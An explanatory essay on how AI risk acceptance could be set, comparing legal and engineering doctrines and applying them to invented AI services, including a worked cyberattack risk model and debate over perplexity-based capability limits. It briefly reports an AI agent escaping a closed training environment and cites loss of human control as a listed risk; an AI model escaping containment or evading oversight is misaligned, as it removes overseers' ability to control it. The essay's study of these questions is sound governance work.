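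A standard may not fill the gap. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If the AI standard does the same, it will make providers' judgements easier to inspect and compare, but a hiring company that tolerates a wrongful rejection rate of 5 per cent could still comply.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

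Under the AI Act, a general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because it could be used to shortlist job applicants. The Act deals separately with the models behind such products. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

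Each signatory writes a safety framework and submits it to the EU's AI Office. The framework must contain acceptance criteria for every systemic risk the company identifies. Every signatory must address four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these four, the company must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels based at least partly on what the model can do. One tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company decides what would count as more dangerous before it builds such a model. The company must also explain why using the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

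The company then has to apply the criteria with a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 60 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test, and a new model completes 52 per cent. The testers may not have found the best way to prompt it, and users may later connect it to better tools. If earlier models gained ten points after release from better prompting and tools, the company should treat the new one as scoring 62 and give it the higher tier's safeguards. The Code also requires the margin to allow for safeguards that fail or that people bypass, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

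If a risk is still unacceptable, the company may not go ahead. It has to add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess the risk again. The Code is more demanding than Article 9 because the company must explain its reasoning as well as decide whether the risk is acceptable. But the Kalkar reactor needed a licence from a public authority before it could run, whereas under the Code the company decides and the AI Office reviews the decision.

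### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Most tiers in the Code are capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which specific safeguards become mandatory. Koessler and colleagues gave the first full account of how these thresholds relate to risk thresholds and to limits on computing power.

| Threshold | What it limits | Suggested use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | An early filter for models that need a closer look | A very imperfect guide to danger |
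| Capability | What the model can do | The trigger for additional safeguards | An indirect measure of harm |
| Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | The basis for choosing capability thresholds | Estimates are still highly unreliable |

Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a remark by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far less. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it might miss a leading model, although it also counts compute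 used to refine a model later. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and more likely to cover such models, but it will also cover a growing number of models that nobody considers especially dangerous.

Capability is a closer measure of risk, but the harm also depends on who uses the model, what they want and what stops them. A model that can write a computer virus is more dangerous on a public website than in a locked laboratory. Policies therefore usually pair a capability threshold with safeguards, and a developer may cross the threshold once those safeguards are in place. Some researchers use "red line" for an ability so dangerous that no safeguard would make it acceptable.

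Koessler and colleagues would derive a capability threshold by first setting the acceptable likelihood and severity of some harm. Analysts would then build a risk model that maps the steps from an AI system's abilities to that harm. They could use the model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. American nuclear regulators similarly use a limit on reactor core damage to support their goals for limiting deaths.

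### A worked model of cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have modelled several kinds of cyberattack by asking experts how an AI model's score on hacking tests would change attackers' chances of success at each step. The following example uses invented figures to show how this method works for attacks in which criminals break into companies' systems and lock their files for ransom.

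| | Without the AI model | With modest help from it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then spreading unnoticed | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks each year | 100 | 270 |
| Damage, at $1 million per attack | $100 million | $270 million |

The damage nearly triples, even though no single input changes very much, because the changes multiply. The number of attempts rises from 2,000 to 3,600, and the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent.

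The developer does not know how much help the model will really give. Suppose that, after seeing its test scores, experts think there is a 70 per cent chance of modest help and a 30 per cent chance of substantial help, which would raise the damage to $600 million a year. The expected damage is then

0.7 × $270 million + 0.3 × $600 million = $369 million

or $269 million more than without the model. If the risk threshold is $300 million of added damage a year, the developer may release it.

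A Bayesian network is a risk model in which each factor has a probability that depends on the factors leading to it, so that new evidence about one factor changes the others. Now suppose the developer runs a trial in which beginners use the model to attack a practice network, and they succeed. The experts had thought this would happen 80 per cent of the time if the help was substantial but only 20 per cent of the time if it was modest. The probability of substantial help becomes

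(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 per cent

This raises the added damage to about $378 million, so the model now exceeds the $300 million limit. The developer would need safeguards that prevented at least 21 per cent of the added damage. The limit can also be used to set a capability threshold. Added damage reaches $300 million when the probability of substantial help is about 39 per cent, so the developer should require additional safeguards at whatever test score leads the experts to that estimate.

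These results are less exact than they look. The estimate of $270 million for modest help, for example, depends on the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. If each of these could be half or twice its estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from about $34 million to $2.2 billion, though all three errors are unlikely to be large and in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each stays within a factor of two 90 per cent of the time, a simulation would put the total between about $81 million and $897 million 90 per cent of the time. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, and the limit lies within it.

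The errors may not be independent, since experts who overestimate criminals' skill will probably do so at every step. The table also omits attacks that nobody has thought of. It still helps show which assumptions matter. In this example, the developer would learn more from a second trial with beginners than from another estimate of the number of criminal groups.

### What companies have written down

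Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure.

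The scores are partly a matter of judgement. The researchers work for SaferAI, and they based their ideal framework on an earlier SaferAI proposal. They also assessed written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. But companies could have scored much higher by adopting practices already in use. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. On risk analysis and evaluation, it would have scored only 39 per cent, the lowest of the four areas, which fits the view that nobody yet knows how to do this part well.

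OpenAI's preparedness framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but did not say what probability would be acceptable. It therefore did not distinguish between a 1 in 100 chance of killing thousands of people and a 1 in a million chance.

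xAI did publish numbers in August 2025. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Anyone can check such limits, which is a real advantage, but they are failure rates on a test rather than limits on harm. If a model answered exactly 1 restricted request in 20, and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a

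1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answer would let the person do, and the limit was the same for every restricted request.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies gave themselves considerable discretion, using phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, a baseline that can rise. Seven of the twelve made no commitment to involve internal auditors. Some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. The trend continued in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

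SB 53 may unintentionally encourage vague commitments. Large developers must publish a framework and can face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company could be fined for exceeding a promised risk limit of 1 in 10,000, but it would be much harder to prove that it had broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The fine is small for such companies, but their lawyers would presumably still prefer the vaguer promise.

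The frameworks also leave out most everyday harm. They focus on catastrophes such as biological attacks, so they don't specify how often a chatbot may recommend the wrong dose of a medicine or encourage a delusion. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the categories they had listed.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that competing companies agree on the same limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the thresholds could move as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argued shared rules would prevent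 cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI says it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. To calculate perplexity, testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

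loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they had met some condition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that this be a concrete milestone in the ability to understand and monitor what AI systems do.

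Perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while models have mastered many older tests of ability. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), responding in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures and credits OpenAI with publishing figures that could help its competitors.

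Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the equivalent figures for Anthropic and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Companies that had reached the perplexity limit would have a reason to put more effort into that stage, even though it brings its own alignment problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates how much a perplexity limit could miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a general index of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

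A company could also manipulate the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite on any test text that includes one. The model could still be extremely capable, because people can express almost anything without that letter. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

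Even two honest companies could get different results from equally good models. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so the whole word also has a probability of 1/4. The first model has a perplexity of 4 on that word and the second has a perplexity of 2. Measuring the loss per character would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a common test text.

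Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what companies would do while the perplexity limit was in force. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large model. A company that ignored the limit, or waited until it loosened, could then use all the stored improvements at once and perhaps nearly reach the level it would have reached without the limit. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods as well. They still support the perplexity limit on its own, because a delay would be useful now and companies could correct an imperfect standard later.

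Their case is stronger if the alternative is no limit at all, and weaker if agreeing on perplexity uses up the political will for something better. They acknowledge this danger but consider it smaller than the benefit. They also think a reasonable third party would have to judge compliance. Altman and Brockman did not say who would do that, where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is a little harsh, since a company that had to prove its safeguards adequate before every step might wait a long time, but it is fair until someone defines "adequate".

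A perplexity limit is a capability threshold and doesn't contain an estimate of harm. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one had strong safeguards and few users while anyone could download the other. To choose the limit in a principled way, companies would still need a risk model like the one for cyberattacks and a decision about how much risk may remain after the safeguards are in place.

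### The case for and against numbers

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about thresholds in September and October 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They were divided about how to justify particular thresholds. The questionnaire also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but the researchers don't list this among the qualities participants generally agreed on. The survey is now two years old, and the researchers warn that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Even so, some participants doubted that thresholds were a suitable way to govern AI.

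One of the better arguments for a numerical limit is that it commits a company before it knows how risky its model is. A developer that has spent a billion dollars training a model has a strong motive to find the remaining risk acceptable. If it set a limit of 1 in 10,000 beforehand and then estimates the risk at 1 in 2,000, it has to add safeguards or openly change its policy. A developer that only promised to avoid "severe" risk can persuade itself that 1 in 2,000 is not severe.

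Putting numbers on risk also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. Suppose it pays $10 million for a safeguard that prevents 0.1 expected deaths from biological attacks, but refuses to pay $1 million for one that prevents 0.1 expected deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals. It is spending $100 million per expected death prevented in the first case and refusing to spend $10 million in the second. The difference might be justified, for example by the chance that a biological attack would be far larger than expected, but without numbers nobody would notice that it needs justifying. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit on risk avoids locking in today's safeguards, because a company can replace them with anything that keeps the risk as low.

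The most serious objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. In the cyberattack example, the same model could pass or fail depending on which plausible inputs the analyst chose. A company that does its own analysis will be tempted to choose the favourable ones, and a numerical limit increases the temptation because a slightly lower estimate can permit a release. Many of the experts surveyed expected companies to underestimate risks in this way, intentionally or not.

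A numerical limit can also make a moral decision look purely technical. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how much benefit justifies a given harm, whether the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be about uncertainty. A company that sets no number still makes these decisions. Stelling and colleagues point out that its choice of safeguards then becomes its risk tolerance, in a form that is hard for outsiders to examine.

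Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They say risk estimates should inform decisions about releasing a model but not determine them until the estimates improve. This seems right for rare catastrophes, where there are no accident statistics and a mistake could kill thousands of people, but less obviously right for common failures. A developer can ask its chatbot 100,000 questions about doses of medicine, have pharmacists check the answers and report the error rate fairly accurately. Companies could therefore apply numerical limits directly to some everyday harms long before such limits would be reliable for biological weapons, yet their existing frameworks mostly set thresholds for catastrophes.

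## Applying each doctrine to one AI service

A risk rule that looks strict can be very lenient towards a product with enough users. Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant for 100 million people. They use it to write letters, fix code and plan holidays, but all the serious harm it does comes from bad advice about medicines and symptoms. All figures for the assistant are assumptions.

| Yearly harm | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
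|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Deaths | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Cost of the harm | £51 million | £154 million | £461 million |

The costs are £271,003 for a serious road injury and £2,411,659 for a road death. They come from Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, which gives 2023 prices despite its title.

The company could add a checker, a second program that reviews every answer about health before the user sees it. It would cost £90 million a year and prevent 40 per cent of the harm, which on the best estimate means 120 injuries and 12 deaths. The checker would also delay or block some good answers, and users would lose about 60p each a year as a result, or £60 million in total.

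### Permitted risk

The doctrine of permitted risk requires very little arithmetic. The assistant is lawful and useful, wrong medical advice is by now a typical risk of chatbots, and the company cannot remove the danger completely without closing the service. A court would still have to decide whether the checker counts as a reasonable precaution, using technical standards or a principle like ALARP.

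Even if the court decided the company should have installed the checker, a conviction for negligent killing would be unlikely. The checker prevents only 40 per cent of the deaths, so any particular victim would probably have died anyway. On the prevailing German view, the company gets the benefit of that doubt.

Schömig's matrix of damage and probability gives a firmer answer, but the answer depends on whether we use the probability that the assistant kills a given user or the probability that it kills anyone. The chance that it kills a given user is tiny, which puts the risk in the "high" class and requires increased care, up to the limit of what is technically possible. That care would include the checker. But the assistant is almost certain to kill somebody this year, and if we use that probability, the matrix makes the whole service unacceptable.

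### The tolerability limits

The assistant easily meets HSE's limits on individual risk. Thirty deaths a year among 100 million users is a yearly risk of 0.3 in a million for each user. The high estimate of 90 deaths raises this to 0.9 in a million, still just within the broadly acceptable region, which ends at 1 in a million. HSE's limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people at once doesn't apply because the deaths happen separately.

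Some users may face a higher risk than the average. If a million users who take several medicines suffer half of the deaths, their yearly risk is 15 in a million. That puts them in the tolerable region, where the company must show that it has satisfied ALARP. Their risk is still well below the upper limit for the public of 1 in 10,000, but with 100 million users, that limit would allow 10,000 deaths a year.

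HSE may still want more regulation if a small risk affects many people, as it did with compulsory hard hats on construction sites. Public concern can have the same effect. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although few people had died in such activities before. The number of people exposed and public concern are both sensible reasons to examine the assistant more closely, but neither sets a limit on the total number of deaths it may cause.

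### ALARP and the price of the checker

ALARP applies even in the broadly acceptable region, so the company still has to consider the checker.

| | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit of the checker | £20 million | £61 million | £184 million |
| Most the company must spend, with a factor of 2 | £41 million | £123 million | £369 million |
| Most the company must spend, with a factor of 10 | £205 million | £615 million | £1,844 million |

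HSE's rule of thumb for low risks to the public is a factor of 2. On the best estimate, the company would have to spend up to £123 million, so it must buy the £90 million checker even though the assistant has already passed every numerical limit.

The checker would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it costs £90 million and prevents only £61 million of harm. The journal article *ALARP* tries to resolve this conflict between the two methods. The case for the stricter method is fairly good here, because the company itself estimates the injuries.

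The result depends heavily on that estimate. With a factor of 2, the company must install the checker if the assistant causes at least 220 serious injuries and 22 deaths a year. The estimates range from well below that threshold to well above it. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions in this way, particularly when they want to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. This company could not show that with any confidence. With the factor of 10 that UKOPA recommends to pipeline companies, the company would have to install the checker under all three estimates.

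How injuries are counted matters almost as much. Pipeline companies divide the yearly cost of a measure by the number of casualties it prevents and compare the result with the value of preventing a death. UKOPA says a casualty generally means someone who dies or suffers life-changing injuries. If every serious injury caused by the assistant were life-changing, the checker would prevent 132 casualties at about £682,000 each, and the company would have to buy it even with a factor of 1. If only the 12 deaths counted, the cost would be £7.5 million per death prevented, or 3.1 times the value of preventing one, and a company using a factor of 2 could refuse.

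The ALARP calculation leaves out the £60 million that users lose. If the company could include this loss, the total cost would be £150 million, and on the best estimate the checker would fail with a factor of 2 but not with a factor of 10.

Some of the lost usefulness would still count, because blocked answers can also hurt people. UKOPA quotes guidance from the Irish energy regulator that a company must balance the risk a precaution removes against any risk it creates. Suppose the checker blocked some warnings to go to hospital, causing 20 serious injuries and two deaths a year. The net benefit would fall to £51 million and the spending limit to £102 million, so the company would still have to install the checker.

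### The service replaced and the levy

A relative standard gives the company an easier time. Suppose that the same health questions would lead to 500 serious injuries a year if users took them all to a search engine, and 100 if they took them all to a doctor or pharmacist. If 30 per cent would have asked a professional, the old ways of getting advice would injure

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 500 = 380 people

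a year, compared with the assistant's 300. The assistant is therefore an improvement even without the checker, and the relative standard doesn't require one.

Without the checker, the company would fail the standard if more than half of its users would otherwise have asked a professional. With the checker, injuries fall to 180, and the company would fail only if more than 80 per cent would have asked one. A company that did not know what its users would otherwise do might reasonably install the checker for that reason alone. Both results assume that people would have asked their questions even without the assistant.

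A compensation fund needs an estimate of valid claims. If the fund paid every victim the amounts in the Transport Scotland figures, it would need £154 million a year, or £1.54 per user, which the company could easily afford. Even if the levy matched the harm the company caused, installing the checker would reduce it by only £61 million. The checker costs £90 million, so a company that cared only about money would not install it. If only a quarter of victims managed to claim, the saving would fall to about £15 million. A flat levy, like the American vaccine tax, would give the company no financial reason to install the checker.

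### Hospital triage

Triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, suits these devices much better because a hospital knows who its patients are and can find out how well its nurses already triage them.

Suppose software sorts a million emergency patients a year, of whom 50,000 need urgent treatment. Nurses miss 10 per cent of the urgent cases and the software misses 7 per cent. If 2 per cent of missed patients die as a result, the nurses' mistakes would kill 100 people a year and the software's would kill 70.

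A test could confirm this before the hospitals relied on it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) borrow an idea from aviation. They propose that a public authority fix an acceptable failure probability for a defined range of inputs, and that engineers then calculate a statistical upper bound on the system's true failure rate. Their tools make small random changes to known inputs and measure how often the answer goes wrong, without access to the model's internals. A simpler test illustrates the principle. If the software misses 70 of 1,000 urgent cases in a representative sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true miss rate is below about 8.5 per cent. It would pass a limit set at the nurses' 10 per cent, but would need a larger test to pass a limit of 8 per cent.

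ALARP also works well. If having a nurse recheck the patients the software was unsure about cost £20 million a year and saved 20 lives worth £48 million, the hospitals would have to pay for it even without a disproportion factor. A hospital that did so would have a good case that the remaining errors were permitted risks. A compensation fund would need about £121 for each patient sorted to cover the 50 remaining deaths, much more than the £1.54 for the assistant, though valid claims would be easier to recognise.

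HSE's tolerability limits are hard to apply here. Across all one million patients, the software's risk is 70 in a million, which is below HSE's upper limit for the public. Among the 50,000 urgent patients, it is 1 in 714, far above that limit. But the risk with nurses is higher, at 1 in 500, and it would be higher still if the emergency department closed. HSE devised its limits for dangers that industry imposes on people who would otherwise be safe, and these patients were already in danger.

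### A catastrophe with no accident record

Now suppose the general-purpose assistant might help someone build a biological weapon that kills a million people. This has never happened, so there is no frequency to measure. One expert puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000, another at 1 in 100,000 and a third at 1 in 10 million. The company could check the identity of anyone who asks for advanced biology help, which would cost £50 million a year and halve the risk.

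| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths a year | Benefit of identity checks | Spending limit, with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | £1.2 billion | £12 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | £12 million | £121 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | £121,000 | £1.2 million |

ALARP requires the identity checks under the two higher estimates but not under the lowest. Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't really settle the disagreement, because the average depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. The mean is about 1 in 3,000, which makes the checks worth £406 million, while the middle estimate makes them worth £12 million.

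*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a model is safe, considers a model with a negligible chance of causing an even worse outcome, an existential catastrophe, whose severity would appear to be infinite. The paper offers ALARP to ease this problem, but no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so ALARP helps only after somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe. Eight billion deaths at the Transport Scotland value would come to about £19,000 trillion, and cutting the yearly chance of that by 1 in 10 million would be worth £1.9 billion. The paper is right that companies need a point at which they can stop reducing risk, but under ALARP they would have to spend a great deal before reaching it.

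If we extend HSE's tolerability line for major accidents to a million deaths, the highest tolerable frequency is 1 in 100 million a year. All three experts' estimates for the biological weapon are above that, so the risk would be intolerable by any of them, even though they differ by a factor of 10,000. But this stretches a line for chemical sites a very long way, and the result depends on the size of the disaster. For an attack that killed 10,000 people, the limit would be 1 in a million a year, and the most optimistic expert's estimate would be below it.

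The limits on individual risk lead to the opposite conclusion. Even on the highest estimate, the average person's yearly chance of dying in the attack is about 1 in 8 million, which is broadly acceptable. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would not object to the assistant.

The other devices contribute less. Under the reasoning in the Kalkar case, a court could require citizens to bear the remaining danger only if the attack were practically impossible, and nobody can show that it is. Applying a relative standard requires knowing how likely the attack would be without the assistant, which is just as uncertain. The baseline could also rise with each new model, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" problem. A fund would need £2.4 trillion on the day of the attack.

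| Device | Everyday assistant | Hospital triage | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted risk | Depends on whether the checker is a reasonable precaution | Probably permitted with nurses' checks | Not permitted unless practically impossible |
| Tolerability limits | Passes | Depends on which patients we count | Fails the societal limit, passes the individual one |
| ALARP | Install the checker, on the best estimate | Pay for nurses' checks | Check identities, on two of three estimates |
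| Service replaced | Passes without the checker | Passes | No reliable baseline |
| Levy | £1.54 per user | £121 per patient | No fund is large enough |

HSE applies the precautionary principle when there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the evidence is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. Its officials then construct credible scenarios, from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, choose one, and regulate as if it were true. For example, if a chemical might cause cancer, they can assume that it does and control it very strictly.

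An AI regulator could do something similar by assuming that a determined person with little training will get past the assistant's filters, and testing how close the assistant would then bring them to having a weapon. This avoids the argument between the three experts. But it gives whoever chooses the scenario a lot of power, because a pessimistic enough scenario would rule out almost any model.

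### A separate threshold for each use

Triage is much easier to judge than a general assistant, so a regulator could set a separate threshold for each use. It might allow one rate of dangerous errors for questions about medicine doses, another for legal advice, and none for help with biological weapons. Levy and Perl's proposal works this way, because their certificate covers only the inputs the authority has defined. The proposal also separates the public decision about how many failures to accept from the engineers' job of measuring them.

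The main objection is that AI has too many uses, and they change too fast, for fixed rules. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) consider the regulatory equivalent of a physical guardrail unrealistic for AI. The Society for Risk Analysis's announcement of their article, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), gives AI's variety as the reason. The boundaries between uses are also blurred. A user can move from planning a holiday to asking whether to bring their heart medicine, and small changes in wording can alter the result. Levy and Perl cite research in which such changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that a statistical assumption behind their own method doesn't always hold, and give language models faced with typing errors as an example.

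A model can also pass a test by being consistent. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, distinguishes stability (giving the same answer across repeated runs) from correctness. For example, an assistant that recommends the same wrong dose every time is stable but incorrect. The study warns that neither property alone shows that a system is fit for its intended use.

A regulator arguably doesn't need a threshold for every use. All the serious harm from the invented assistant comes from its advice about medicines and symptoms, so one good threshold for that advice would be enough, and uses such as holiday planning would need none. The regulator would still have to add up whatever thresholds it set. If it allowed ten deaths a year for each of 50 uses, a single assistant could cause 500 deaths a year without breaking any rule. Aviation regulators avoided this by starting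 with a total and dividing it among the ways an aircraft can fail.

### Duties of process

Coglianese and Crum would use management-based regulation, which they call a leash. The law requires companies to find and control their own risks but leaves many of the details to them. The company with the assistant might have to search for dangerous answers, test the checker, record its reasons for installing or rejecting it, and show the records to inspectors.

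This suits a product that changes every few months, and it doesn't require anyone to invent a failure rate. *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) similarly contrasts approaches that quantify risk with those that reject the "false certainty" of quantification, and recommends embracing ambiguity. The biological weapon table illustrates the problem, since its figures look exact but come from three guesses.

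However, a company could carry out every step and still leave the checker out. It might truthfully record that £90 million is more than £61 million. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI safety frameworks for not answering the question "How safe is safe enough?", and under a duty of process the company can answer it privately.

Adding a rule about results may help less than it seems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that such rules become less strict once a regulator publishes guidance on how to comply. The regulator's enforcement policy often states or implies that a company which followed the guidance need only correct the failure going forward. In practice, the company's main job is then to design and run a governance system. If the assistant injured a patient, a company with an excellent governance system would owe nothing beyond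 a correction.

Coglianese and Crum reply that a leash protects people only when a human holds it firmly, so companies need oversight from a regulator with enough staff and expertise to question their decisions. This is persuasive, but the regulator could also set some numbers within the process. For instance, it might require the company to use a disproportion factor of at least 2, which would be enough to require the checker. Without such a requirement or a very capable inspector, the company can make its own constraints as loose as it likes.

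### A cap on catastrophic risk with ALARP below it

HSE's framework already combines an upper limit with ALARP, and a regulator could adapt the combination to AI. A cap would limit the risk of catastrophe, whatever the model's benefits. ALARP would apply to catastrophic risk below the cap and to all everyday harm. In the invented case, the cap would cover the risk of the biological weapon and ALARP would require the checker. Both are needed because the assistant's everyday harm is within the numerical limits and ALARP gives conflicting results for the weapon.

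Companies have not yet set such a cap. Stelling and colleagues recommend that each company state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, and keep this limit separate from the capability levels that trigger safeguards. One objection is that a company cannot show it is under the cap. With a cap of 1 in a million a year, two of the experts would stop the release and the third would allow it, so the decision would depend on which expert the company hired.

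A regulator can respond in two ways. It can require the company to use the most pessimistic estimate that independent experts consider credible, so that disagreement counts against release. Or it can use the cap to choose a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and test the model against that instead. Both err on the side of caution. Koessler and colleagues treat this as one of the trade-offs in setting any threshold, because someone has to decide how many safe models to hold back for each dangerous one that gets through. Holding back many safe models seems right when the risk is an attack that could kill a million people, but the same ratio would be excessive when the risk is wrong advice about cough medicine.

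A capability threshold is only a stand-in for the cap, so a company might meet the threshold for years without anyone checking whether it still matched the cap. The regulator would have to repeat the calculation whenever new evidence appeared about what attackers can do.

### Refusing to release without evidence

The strictest option is to keep a model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that high-risk AI needs such evidence, as nuclear power does. For rare events with enormous effects, the paper particularly emphasizes understanding how the system works, because a good record so far reveals little about them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers set thresholds beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model, and leave a margin between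 those thresholds and the worst plausible failure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to a similar condition in a draft of the EU's Code of Practice.

The best objection is that refusal would also harm people. If the regulator withdrew the assistant, its users would go back to search engines, doctors and pharmacists, and on the earlier assumptions 380 of them would be seriously injured each year instead of 300. Everyone would also lose its help with letters and code. The company might be unable to gather the missing evidence without letting people use the product.

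This objection is convincing for everyday harm, and the sensible response is a limited release with the checker switched on. The best estimate is that a trial with a million users would lead to about two serious injuries a year. Investigators could follow up the users who asked about medicines.

The objection is much weaker for the biological weapon. A small trial would almost certainly pass without an attack whichever expert was right, so early release would teach the company very little about the danger. The company also could not withdraw the weapon afterwards, whereas it could withdraw a faulty update.

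Regulators have refused dangerous designs without an agreed accident rate. HSE explains that Britain's nuclear inspectors would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl because its design had an identifiable flaw: under certain conditions, a loss of liquid coolant would speed up the nuclear reaction. An AI regulator could similarly refuse a model if testers with no training in biology got working instructions from it despite its safeguards. The three experts would not have to agree on anything first.

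A model that passes such a test is harder to judge, since the testers may have missed something. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that the risk is absent, but it accepts that repeated failure to find a danger, despite thorough searching, may be evidence of that. A developer could therefore get permission without proving that the danger is absent, which is impossible, provided that people outside the company had done much of the searching.
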